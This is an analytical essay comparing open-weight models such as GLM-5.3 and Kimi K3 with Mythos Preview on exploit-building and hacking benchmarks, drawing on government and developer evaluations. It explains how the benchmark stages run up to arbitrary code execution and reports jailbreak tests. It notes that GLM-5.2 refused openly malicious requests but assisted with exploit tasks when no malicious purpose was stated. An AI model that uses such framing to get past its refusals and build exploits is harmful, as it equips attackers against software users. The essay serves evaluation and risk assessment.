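According to Epoch, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to members of Project Glasswing on 7 April was much stronger than an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because some of the published scores came from that early version, and because several older benchmarks couldn't separate the two models, which both scored near the maximum. The difference showed on harder benchmarks such as ExploitGym, where a model gets descriptions of 898 real flaws in browser code, the Linux operating system and ordinary programs, and has to exploit each one to run arbitrary code.

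Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided usage credits, so these organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a data-transfer program whose code many people and AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage there was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

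### Two predictions for Mythos Preview

AISI's lag and Epoch's trend can give two quite different dates for an open-weight match. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, so the simpler prediction, which adds AISI's lag of four to seven months, is a match between 7 August and 7 November 2026.

The other prediction starts from the trend for closed models. If Mythos Preview came seven months early, that trend would not have reached its level until about 7 November 2026. If followers stay four to seven months behind the trend, they would reach that level between 7 March and 7 June 2027, 11 to 14 months after the announcement.

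Amodei's range, counted from the same day, runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 April 2027 and overlaps each prediction by one month. Its midpoint is nine months, halfway between the predictions' midpoints of 5.5 and 12.5 months. This is surely a coincidence, because AISI and Epoch published their figures after he spoke. Still, his range is about what it would be reasonable to give without knowing which prediction to believe.

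The constant-lag prediction assumes that followers need no more time to copy a large advance than a small one. That could be true if the hard part is discovering what works, and other developers can repeat it fairly quickly once they know it works. The trend prediction assumes that followers improve at their own steady pace, however far the leader jumps. That would make more sense if chips and money limit their progress.

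The trend prediction is the less certain of the two, since Epoch's interval of 3 to 13 months alone gives a range from November 2026 to December 2027. It also mixes two kinds of lag, because AISI measured how far followers were behind particular models rather than behind a trend. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes Opus 4.6 as a notable jump. If Opus 4.6 was two months ahead of the trend, GLM-5.2 was only about two months behind it, and the earliest date moves from March to January 2027. IAPS also cites a British government estimate that hacking capabilities now double every four months, down from eight. If progress has sped up that much, a straight line from early 2025 makes Mythos Preview look further ahead of the trend than it was.

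The constant-lag prediction depends heavily on which lag one uses:

| Measurement | Lag in months | Same lag after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | 4 | August 2026 |
| Hacking tests, AISI | 4 to 7 | August to November 2026 |
| Hacking index, Barry | 6 to 7 | October to November 2026 |
| Twelve security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues | 5.4 to 10 | September 2026 to February 2027 |
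| Achievements on real software, Lbath and colleagues | 9.9 to 13.7 | February to May 2027 |

The seven-month lead Epoch reports mostly concerns exploits, so the trend prediction applies best to the strict reading of the forecast. If Mythos Preview was barely ahead of the trend at finding flaws, open-weight models should match it at discovery alone sooner, closer to the constant-lag dates.

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". That favours the constant-lag prediction, at least for building exploits. But on Epoch's broader index, Barry places GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February,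 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

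## Government tests of the Chinese models

On the strict reading, Amodei's forecast comes true only if testers other than the developer confirm that an open-weight model equals Mythos Preview. Between July and October 2026, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan published results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three models were evaluated on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 scored far below Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored close to Mythos Preview, but it's unclear whether it finishes as many exploits.

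### How ExploitBench works

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench to measure how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. It has 41 tasks, each about a recent flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. According to CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, the model gets a version of V8 that still contains the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The patch shows which lines of code changed, so the model hardly has to look for the flaw. ExploitBench therefore tests almost nothing but exploitation, the skill in which Mythos Preview's advance was clearest.

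Each task has 16 graded steps. The first ones involve reaching the flawed code and making V8 crash. In later steps, the model has to read and write memory at addresses of its choosing, and then control which instruction the program runs next. The last step is arbitrary code execution. A grading tool runs the code the model submits and checks what happens, so a model gets no credit for just describing an attack convincingly.

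The score is the percentage of all 656 steps (16 for each of 41 flaws) that the model achieves. Models with similar scores can differ widely in how many flaws they turn into finished exploits. A model that fully exploits 20 flaws and gets nowhere with the other 21 scores 49%, while one that gets exactly halfway on all 41 scores 50% without finishing any exploit. The first model is a much greater threat to a browser, so it helps to know how often a model reached arbitrary code execution as well as its score.

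### GLM-5.2 in July

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI also gave both models a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, which involve breaking into a small program or system to read hidden text. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of these, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview.

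The two gaps are easier to compare as odds, which CAISI also uses in its combined scale. Mythos Preview's odds of achieving a given step on ExploitBench were about five times GLM-5.2's, and its odds of solving a given puzzle were about three times GLM-5.2's. GLM-5.2 was therefore further behind at building exploits than at solving puzzles. CAISI's overall rating, which puts GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, averages over this difference.

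Outside hacking, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview depended heavily on the test. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored within about three points of Mythos Preview and beat it on one. Both models scored above 95% on most of these sets, so the problems were too easy to separate them. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. The gap was much larger on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. Mythos Preview scored 80.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%.

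Under the loose reading of the forecast, the mathematics results alone could have supported a claim in July that an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on "broad measures of general ability". PortBench is a good reason not to make that claim, because it is unpublished and leaves much more room for stronger models to score higher. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test of its own.

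CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests it wrote to have an openly malicious purpose, such as developing an attack or evading a common defence. It tried the requests on their own and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused in up to 300 messages per task. An attacker could presumably get its help by asking for an exploit without mentioning the malicious purpose.

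### GPT-5.5 and the difference between puzzles and exploits

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, got close to Mythos Preview much sooner than any Chinese developer's model did. On the hardest of the British institute's short tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. In under eleven minutes, GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert about 12 hours. It also completed the whole attack on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No model had yet succeeded in "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems.

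CAISI found much the same with its own puzzles, where GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so GPT-5.5's lead could be due to chance. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, 16.5 points below Mythos Preview, which is too large a gap to be due to chance.

The forecast is hard to judge from tests that use puzzles or a single network. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on those tests within weeks but was still well behind at turning flaws into attacks. A Chinese model that equals Mythos Preview at puzzles could have the same weakness.

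Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the British institute thought GPT-5.5's results suggested the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. If so, Anthropic probably didn't depend on a method that only it knew, which would make it easier for Chinese developers to follow. But OpenAI has far more computing power than Chinese developers do, so its speed is a poor guide to theirs.

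### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their test results for the model on 23 July and updated them on 12 August. They ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3's position on the combined hacking scale is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' positions.

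Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, completing an average of about five of the 16 steps for each flaw, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. This rules Kimi K3 out on the strict reading of the forecast, since a model that can't finish an exploit for a known flaw, even when given the patch, is unlikely to exploit unknown flaws reliably.

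Kimi K3 did much better on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Four closed models that were already publicly available had also completed the attack, the two most reliable in six and seven of ten attempts.

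The right comparison for the forecast is Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps in AISI's earlier test, not the American average of 28.5. The higher figure must come from later models or from a stronger version of Mythos Preview. About three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 was five steps behind it. If AISI tested the early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, the real gap is wider. The numbers of completed attacks are too small to add much. Kimi K3 completed one and Mythos Preview completed three, but the difference could be due to luck, because a model with a 30% success rate will complete one attack or none in ten attempts about 15% of the time.

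Kimi K3 could get this far in the network attack without finishing an exploit on ExploitBench, probably because the attack relies more on stolen passwords and sticking to a long plan than on corrupting a browser's memory. These skills seem fairly separate. Kimi K3 was closer to Mythos Preview on networks, and GPT-5.5 was close on networks and puzzles, but neither was close on exploits.

"The Last Ones" has also become an easy test for the best closed models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their hacking safeguards turned off, the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

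Mythos Preview would quite possibly fail on Zero Energy as well, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above it on ExploitBench. A Chinese model therefore doesn't have to solve Zero Energy for the forecast to come true.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. The fullest account of an official test comes from Japan. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, describes results that Japan's AI Safety Institute released on 30 October. (The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency and shares the abbreviation AISI with the British one.)

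The Japanese institute had already published a test of GLM-5.2 on 2 October and concluded that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then, GLM-5.3 had been out for seven weeks and others were reporting that it was much better at attacks, so the institute repeated the test with GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 steps out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute examined the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it may have written working exploits without submitting them. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of exchanges.

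The institute then changed three settings in the harness. It sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new message, kept the reasoning it received in the model's context, and explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 now called the grading tool 181 times instead of 19, and its average rose to 8.34 steps, or 52.1%. GLM-5.2 improved much less, to 3.37 steps, or 21.0%. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it couldn't tell how much each mattered.

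After the changes, GLM-5.3 reached arbitrary code execution on seven tasks. On an eighth, it gained control of which instruction would run next, which the institute counts in the same top tier. GLM-5.2 never reached this tier, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached it once. GLM-5.3 reached at least the third of the institute's five tiers on 31 tasks, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8 and 5 for GLM-5.2.

All 41 tasks took GLM-5.3 about 74 hours of running time and cost an estimated $679 at list prices. That is just under $17 per task, and less than $100 for each exploit that achieved arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.3 needed more tokens than the other two models to reach the first tier, but its tokens are cheap, so this cost only $3.70 per task on average, about half as much as with Opus 4.8. Lambert estimates that running a model like Mythos would cost $10,000 a day, but that expense would matter little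 if a model this cheap could do the same work.

### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

The Japanese test didn't include Mythos Preview, so the table combines ExploitBench scores, in per cent, from different testers. It includes Z.ai's own figures, which KrASIA reported, for comparison. The Japanese scores for the GLM models are from after the settings were changed.

| Model | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Japan's institute | Z.ai |
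|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | – | 32.6 | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 24 | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61 (best of three attempts) | – | 52.1 | 54.4 |

CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%, but the two figures may not be comparable. As 日本時事新聞 notes, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts at each task and counted the best, which usually produces a higher score than a single attempt. CAISI's July assessment, the source of the Mythos Preview score, mentions no such rule. The Japanese institute gave GLM-5.3 one attempt per task and got a score nine points lower than CAISI's, so much of the apparent lead over Mythos Preview may come from the extra attempts.

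Without the best-of-three figure, GLM-5.3 is three to five points behind Mythos Preview. A model's score can vary about that much between testers. GLM-5.2's scores range from 21.0% to 24.4%, and the two scores for Opus 4.8 are 5.5 points apart. The official tests therefore can't show whether GLM-5.3 or Mythos Preview is better on this measure. They do show fairly clearly that GLM-5.3 had passed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, because it leads both by more than ten points whichever score one uses.

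GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could still differ in how many exploits they finish. In the Japanese scoring, a model that reaches arbitrary code execution gets all 16 steps for that task. GLM-5.3's seven finished exploits accounted for 112 of its roughly 342 steps, and the other 230 came from partial progress on 34 flaws. It made good progress on almost all the flaws but finished about one exploit in six.

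The most capable models in the July test finished 20 exploits on average, but UK AISI and CAISI don't say which models those were, and CAISI's earlier assessment doesn't give a count for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score of about 375 steps could mean 20 finished exploits and between two and three steps on each of the other flaws, or seven finished exploits and nearly eight steps on each of the others. In the first case, it would have produced almost three times as many working exploits as GLM-5.3, and in the second, about the same number.

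GLM-5.3 arrived in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and two months before Amodei's window opened. If it counts as a match, he would have overestimated the lag. The official ExploitBench results make a match plausible on the loose reading, but they aren't enough on the strict reading because ExploitBench doesn't include unknown flaws or whole networks.

### Why GLM-5.2 has more than one official score

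CAISI's July assessment gives GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, and the joint report from two weeks later gives it 24%. Neither report explains the difference.

Chance could explain some of the 2.6-point difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. CAISI gives a standard error of 0.9 points for its score. If the later score had a similar error, a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty.

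The set-ups may also have differed. For the July assessment, CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, and tuned its harness to closely resemble the public version. It also turned on a setting, AutoNudge, which presumably prompts a model to continue when it stops too early. The joint report gives no such details for its ExploitBench runs. These details can matter a lot. In the Japanese tests, three changes to the harness raised GLM-5.2's score by 3.5 points and GLM-5.3's by 48.

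Another possible cause is that CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and used this version because Z.ai appeared to serve it to customers. It first reproduced Z.ai's published results on two other tests to check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had weakened the model, so compression is a less likely explanation than the harness.

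For GLM-5.2 it hardly matters which score is right, because it was more than 30 points behind Mythos Preview on either.

### What these tests leave out

The tests make attacking look easier than it is in several ways. The Japanese institute ran V8 on its own, 日本時事新聞 reports, but a real browser runs V8 inside a sandbox, a barrier meant to stop an attacker who controls one part of the program from reaching the rest. An exploit that succeeds on ExploitBench would still have to get through the sandbox before it could take over a computer. "The Last Ones" is also easier to attack than a real network because nobody is defending it.

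All 41 flaws are also public, and a model's training data may have included analyses of them or even finished exploits. The institute couldn't tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its attacks or reproduced them from its training data. Memorization is a less likely explanation for GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2. Z.ai built both on the same base model, according to KrASIA, so GLM-5.3's initial training can't have included more about these flaws, though its post-training could have. The score also doesn't prove that a model used the flaw it was given, because the grading tool checks only whether an attack worked. Identifying the weakness it used would require reviewing the submitted code and the logs.

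Other features of the tests probably make the open-weight models look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands. CAISI stopped each model after 300 messages on an ExploitBench task and limited the puzzles to a million tokens, counting input tokens at a reduced rate. An attacker could set much higher limits. Attackers could also retrain an open-weight model for hacking or build it better tools, which the government testers made little effort to do. The Japanese institute would have published a score of 3.8% for GLM-5.3 if it hadn't checked its logs. It pointed out that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

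The test conditions also favored the closed models. CAISI ran Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without their system-level safeguards, the filters that developers put around a model to block dangerous requests, but kept the refusals trained into the models themselves. This was the right choice for assessing the forecast, which is about what the models can do. However, the public can only use the closed models with the filters on, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the version CAISI tested. A criminal without special access might therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a closed model that scores twice as high.

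The Japanese institute wants defenders to use results like these when they decide which flaws to fix first. Security teams already rank flaws by technical severity, whether anyone has exploited them, and how likely someone is to do so soon. The institute would add whether an open-weight model has exploited the flaw in testing. It hasn't yet tested whether this leads to better decisions, and it warns against postponing a patch just because a model failed.

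ExploitBench will soon be unable to separate the strongest models. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eatransform's *OpenAIのGPT-6 Astra、脆弱性の攻撃コード化ベンチマークで満点100%を記録* (2026). Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, low enough that the test can still show when a Chinese model has clearly overtaken it, provided that the testers give both models the same number of attempts.

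## What Z.ai and Anthropic each measured

Z.ai and Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 themselves, but compared it with different Anthropic models. Z.ai reported in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 was well behind Anthropic's best model, Mythos 5 (released in June), at building exploits. Anthropic reported in September that other developers had caught up with Mythos Preview, its model from April. These results can both be right because Mythos Preview is weaker than Mythos 5. Amodei's forecast was about Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's comparison is the relevant one, but some of Z.ai's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 had not caught up as fully as Anthropic implied.

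### Z.ai's launch results

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks of safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model for hacking tasks, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after those two weeks, which would be around 28 August. Anyone could then download the model, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

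Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives results for three hacking tests. The table shows some of the models Z.ai included.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (% of tasks) | 84.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (% of steps) | 54.4 | 24.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, two hours (tasks solved) | 105 | 29 | 36 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
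| ExploitGym, six hours (tasks solved) | 130 | 39 | 70 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

Baptista and Chen attribute the figures in the Mythos 5 column to that model, and so does eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But the model card labels them "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only the fallback could make their scores differ. It presumably means that a weaker Anthropic model answered any request that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. If that happened often, the scores understate what Mythos 5 can do. It can't have happened often on ExploitBench, where 78.0% is nearly twice the score of Opus 4.8. On CyberGym, it's hard to tell because all the scores are so close together.

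### Why GLM-5.3 led on CyberGym and trailed on the other tests

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in a program. The model gets the program's source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. For example, the model would have to make a picture that crashes a faulty picture viewer.

News reports made this sound more like discovery. Baptista and Chen described CyberGym as a test of whether a model can identify flaws and confirm that they are real. noze's *GLM-5.3* correctly says that CyberGym does not measure the ability to find vulnerabilities. The model is given a description of a flaw that someone has already found.

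ExploitGym starts roughly where CyberGym stops. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained for Anthropic, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that the model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it. In the picture viewer example, it would start with the picture that causes the crash. The model then has to turn the crash into an attack that runs its own code on a target machine, with more power than the machine should allow, and use that power to read a hidden text. The test generates a new text each time, so the model can't have memorised it. A second model checks that the attack used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

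A model can be excellent at crashing a program but poor at taking control of it. Causing a crash often requires only knowing which input the program handles wrongly, but taking control also requires the attacker to determine exactly what ends up where in memory.

Z.ai's own figures show that CyberGym scores are a poor measure of how well a model can produce exploits. GLM-5.2 is less than seven points behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym but more than 50 points behind on ExploitBench, and it never finished an exploit in the Japanese institute's tests. All eight models on the model card scored between 77.2% and 84.5% on CyberGym, so any strong model does fairly well on it.

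GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym is also too small to show which model is better. Z.ai ran its model once on each of 1,507 tasks, so the lead amounts to about ten tasks. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, and a second run could easily put Mythos 5 ahead. On this evidence, the two models are about equally good at reproducing flaws.

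The test conditions seem reasonable. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, without web tools. It also removed the records of past changes to the code, which might have shown the model how the developers had fixed the flaw. The CyberGym test had no time limit, which favours models that keep working for a long time over quick ones.

Time mattered a lot on ExploitGym, and Z.ai measured it in an unusual way. It adjusted each open-weight model's running time to a standard speed, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much within the same limit. After two hours, GLM-5.3 had solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 had solved 36. After six hours, when Kimi K3 could have written about as much as GLM-5.3 could in two, it had solved 70. GLM-5.3's lead is still clear when the models can write similar amounts, but it is much smaller.

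Extra time also helped the American models more than GLM-5.3. With six hours instead of two, GLM-5.3 solved 24% more tasks, while Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved about 36% more. GLM-5.3 may run out of useful approaches sooner. The six-hour results probably better indicate what a determined attacker could do, since a ransomware gang has no reason to stop after two hours.

### Z.ai's figures set against Mythos Preview

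Z.ai didn't include Mythos Preview in its comparison, but Anthropic published that model's ExploitGym result in May. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks (17.5%) in two hours. Z.ai used only 869 of the tasks, and GLM-5.3 solved 105 of them (12.1%). GLM-5.3's success rate was therefore about 70% of Mythos Preview's. With six hours, GLM-5.3 reached 15.0%, still below Mythos Preview's two-hour result.

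Even if GLM-5.3 had solved all 29 missing tasks, it would have had 134 successes in two hours, still fewer than Mythos Preview's 157. The gap may be wider, because the 157 includes only attacks that used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured the hidden text 226 times if attacks through other flaws are included. The model card doesn't specify whether Z.ai included such attacks in its count. If it did, GLM-5.3 had less than half as many successes as Mythos Preview.

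The two models are much closer on ExploitBench, as the official tests also showed. Z.ai's 54.4% for GLM-5.3 may be slightly too high, though, because the company appears to have counted a step as completed if the model managed it in any of three runs.

Mythos 5 is well ahead of both, with 78.0% on ExploitBench and 181 tasks on ExploitGym in two hours. So Z.ai could truthfully report a large gap even though its model was already close to Mythos Preview on one of the two exploit tests.

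### The 2,436 flaws

None of these three tests involves finding a flaw that nobody knows about. For that, the main evidence in Z.ai's launch was a count of what GLM-5.3 had found in real software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) gives it as 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. They were in operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, among other places, and some were about 40 years old. (Age says little about difficulty, since a flaw can survive for decades simply because nobody looked at that part of the code.)

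The total of 2,436 reported flaws is Z.ai's own count. The company keeps a disclosure ledger, which noze discusses, but an entry shows only that Z.ai reported a possible flaw. Confirmation comes when the software's maintainers agree that the flaw exists and fix it, and SC Media does not say how many of the 2,436 they had accepted.

That figure matters because automated searches produce many worthless results. noze points out that CyberGym reports 759 crashes from one search, among which manual checks confirmed only 9 previously unknown vulnerabilities. At that rate, 2,436 crashes would contain about 29. The true number is probably far higher, because Z.ai had presumably filtered its list before publishing it and GLM-5.3 is a much stronger model than those available when CyberGym came out, but it could still be well below 2,436.

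Anthropic's counts for Mythos Preview have some of the same problems, though more outsiders were involved. Fasano and colleagues write that the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. Those defenders had different software, budgets and amounts of time, so the roughly four-to-one ratio between the totals is very weak evidence of which model is better at finding flaws.

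### Anthropic's count of working exploits

Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September, a month after the weights came out. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and described GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete exploits without human help. They found that GLM-5.3's safeguards usually failed in simulated tests of misuse, while those on Claude models held.

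The number of working exploits each model built bears most directly on the forecast. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article for the web-hosting company Donweb, reports that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic evidently let each model try each of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws ten times, which would make 410 attempts.

GLM-5.3 thus succeeded in 12.2% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. To see whether that could be luck, suppose that both models really have the same chance of success, 106 in 820 or 12.9%, and that every attempt is independent of the others. The standard error of the difference is then

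√(0.129 × 0.871 × (1/410 + 1/410)) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is about 0.6 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much more than half the time.

The attempts weren't fully independent, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. A model that exploits a flaw once will probably do it again, so ten attempts at one flaw provide less information about its general ability than single attempts at ten flaws. In the extreme case, where all ten attempts at a flaw always end the same way, each model would have only 41 independent results, the standard error would be about 7.4 points, and the difference would be 0.2 standard errors. But the comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both models faced the same flaws, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. The right standard error depends on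 the results for each flaw, but six extra successes on 41 flaws in one program would be a poor basis for calling Mythos Preview better in general.

The counts don't show that the models are equal either. Even if the attempts had been independent, the counts would be consistent with Mythos Preview succeeding anywhere from about 20% less often than GLM-5.3 to 60% more often. They do make it unlikely that Mythos Preview completes three times as many of these exploits, a possibility the official scores alone had left open.

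The totals also don't show how the successes were spread across the flaws. Fifty successes could mean that GLM-5.3 exploited five flaws every time and the other 36 never, or that it exploited all 41 at least once. The second would be much worse for defenders, since an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. In the May tests, Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws when they combined two versions of the harness with three trials each. The Japanese institute's count of seven for GLM-5.3 came from one attempt at each flaw, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

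A count of successes also doesn't measure how good the exploits are. Cheng and colleagues describe a flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. An attacker who may get only one chance would value that reliability highly. One of ExploitBench's creators had discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with the person who wrote a known exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. GLM-5.3 may be able to build equally reliable exploits, but the count of 50 doesn't show whether it can.

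GLM-5.3 is about level with Mythos Preview in Anthropic's count but clearly behind it on ExploitGym. The most likely reason is that Anthropic's count covers only V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, while ExploitGym also includes the Linux kernel and many ordinary programs. GLM-5.3 may be better at attacking V8 than other software. ExploitBench also gives the model the patch for each flaw, and ExploitGym has a strict time limit. Anthropic's harness may also have suited GLM-5.3 better than Z.ai's did, and the Japanese institute's experience shows how much the harness can change results.

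The evidence of a match is therefore good on browser exploits but weaker on exploits in general. Neither company's benchmark results nor the official tests are enough to satisfy the strict reading of the forecast.

### What each company had to gain

Z.ai is a listed company that wants customers to choose its model over more expensive American ones. Its most marketable result, a CyberGym score that let it rank itself ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI, came from the least informative of its three tests. KrASIA reported that co-founder Tang Jie presented GLM-5.3 as "ready for cyber defense", which sounds better than saying the model is good at attacks. But Z.ai also published two tests that its model lost by a wide margin. A company has little reason to invent such results, so they deserve more trust than the CyberGym lead or the count of 2,436 flaws.

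Z.ai's choice of Mythos 5 for comparison doesn't look misleading either. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were Anthropic's current models, and Z.ai's ExploitBench results would have looked better next to those of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's interests are more complicated because it sells closed models. Its report that a Chinese open-weight model had dangerous abilities and poor safeguards supported the testing rules Amodei wanted. The report came out during a public dispute with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) notes that both sides had substantial commercial interests at stake. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills, but OpenAI sells closed models too.

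The report also let Anthropic show that it had been right to expect the abilities of Mythos Preview to spread. But in May, Cheng and colleagues had written that they expected "Mythos-level models" to become widely available in the next 6–12 months, or between late November 2026 and late May 2027. Four months later, others at Anthropic announced that such models had arrived. If that is true, the spread took less time than Anthropic had expected. If Anthropic had only wanted to vindicate its chief executive, it would have done better to wait until the middle of October.

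The admission also hurt Anthropic and probably displeased its investors. Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as too powerful to sell, and was now conceding that a company with far fewer chips had built something similar in under five months and given it away. The harm was limited, however, because Anthropic no longer relied on Mythos Preview, its April model. It could point to Mythos 5, which was still well ahead in Z.ai's own results.

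The best reason to believe Anthropic's count is that anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the attempts, so publishing an inflated figure would be risky. The Japanese institute's test was published a month later and used a different harness, but its rate was similar, with seven exploits in 41 attempts where Anthropic's 12.2% would predict five. The figure for Mythos Preview is harder to check because Anthropic decides who can use that model. But Anthropic could use that figure to exaggerate GLM-5.3's relative success only by understating its own model's success.

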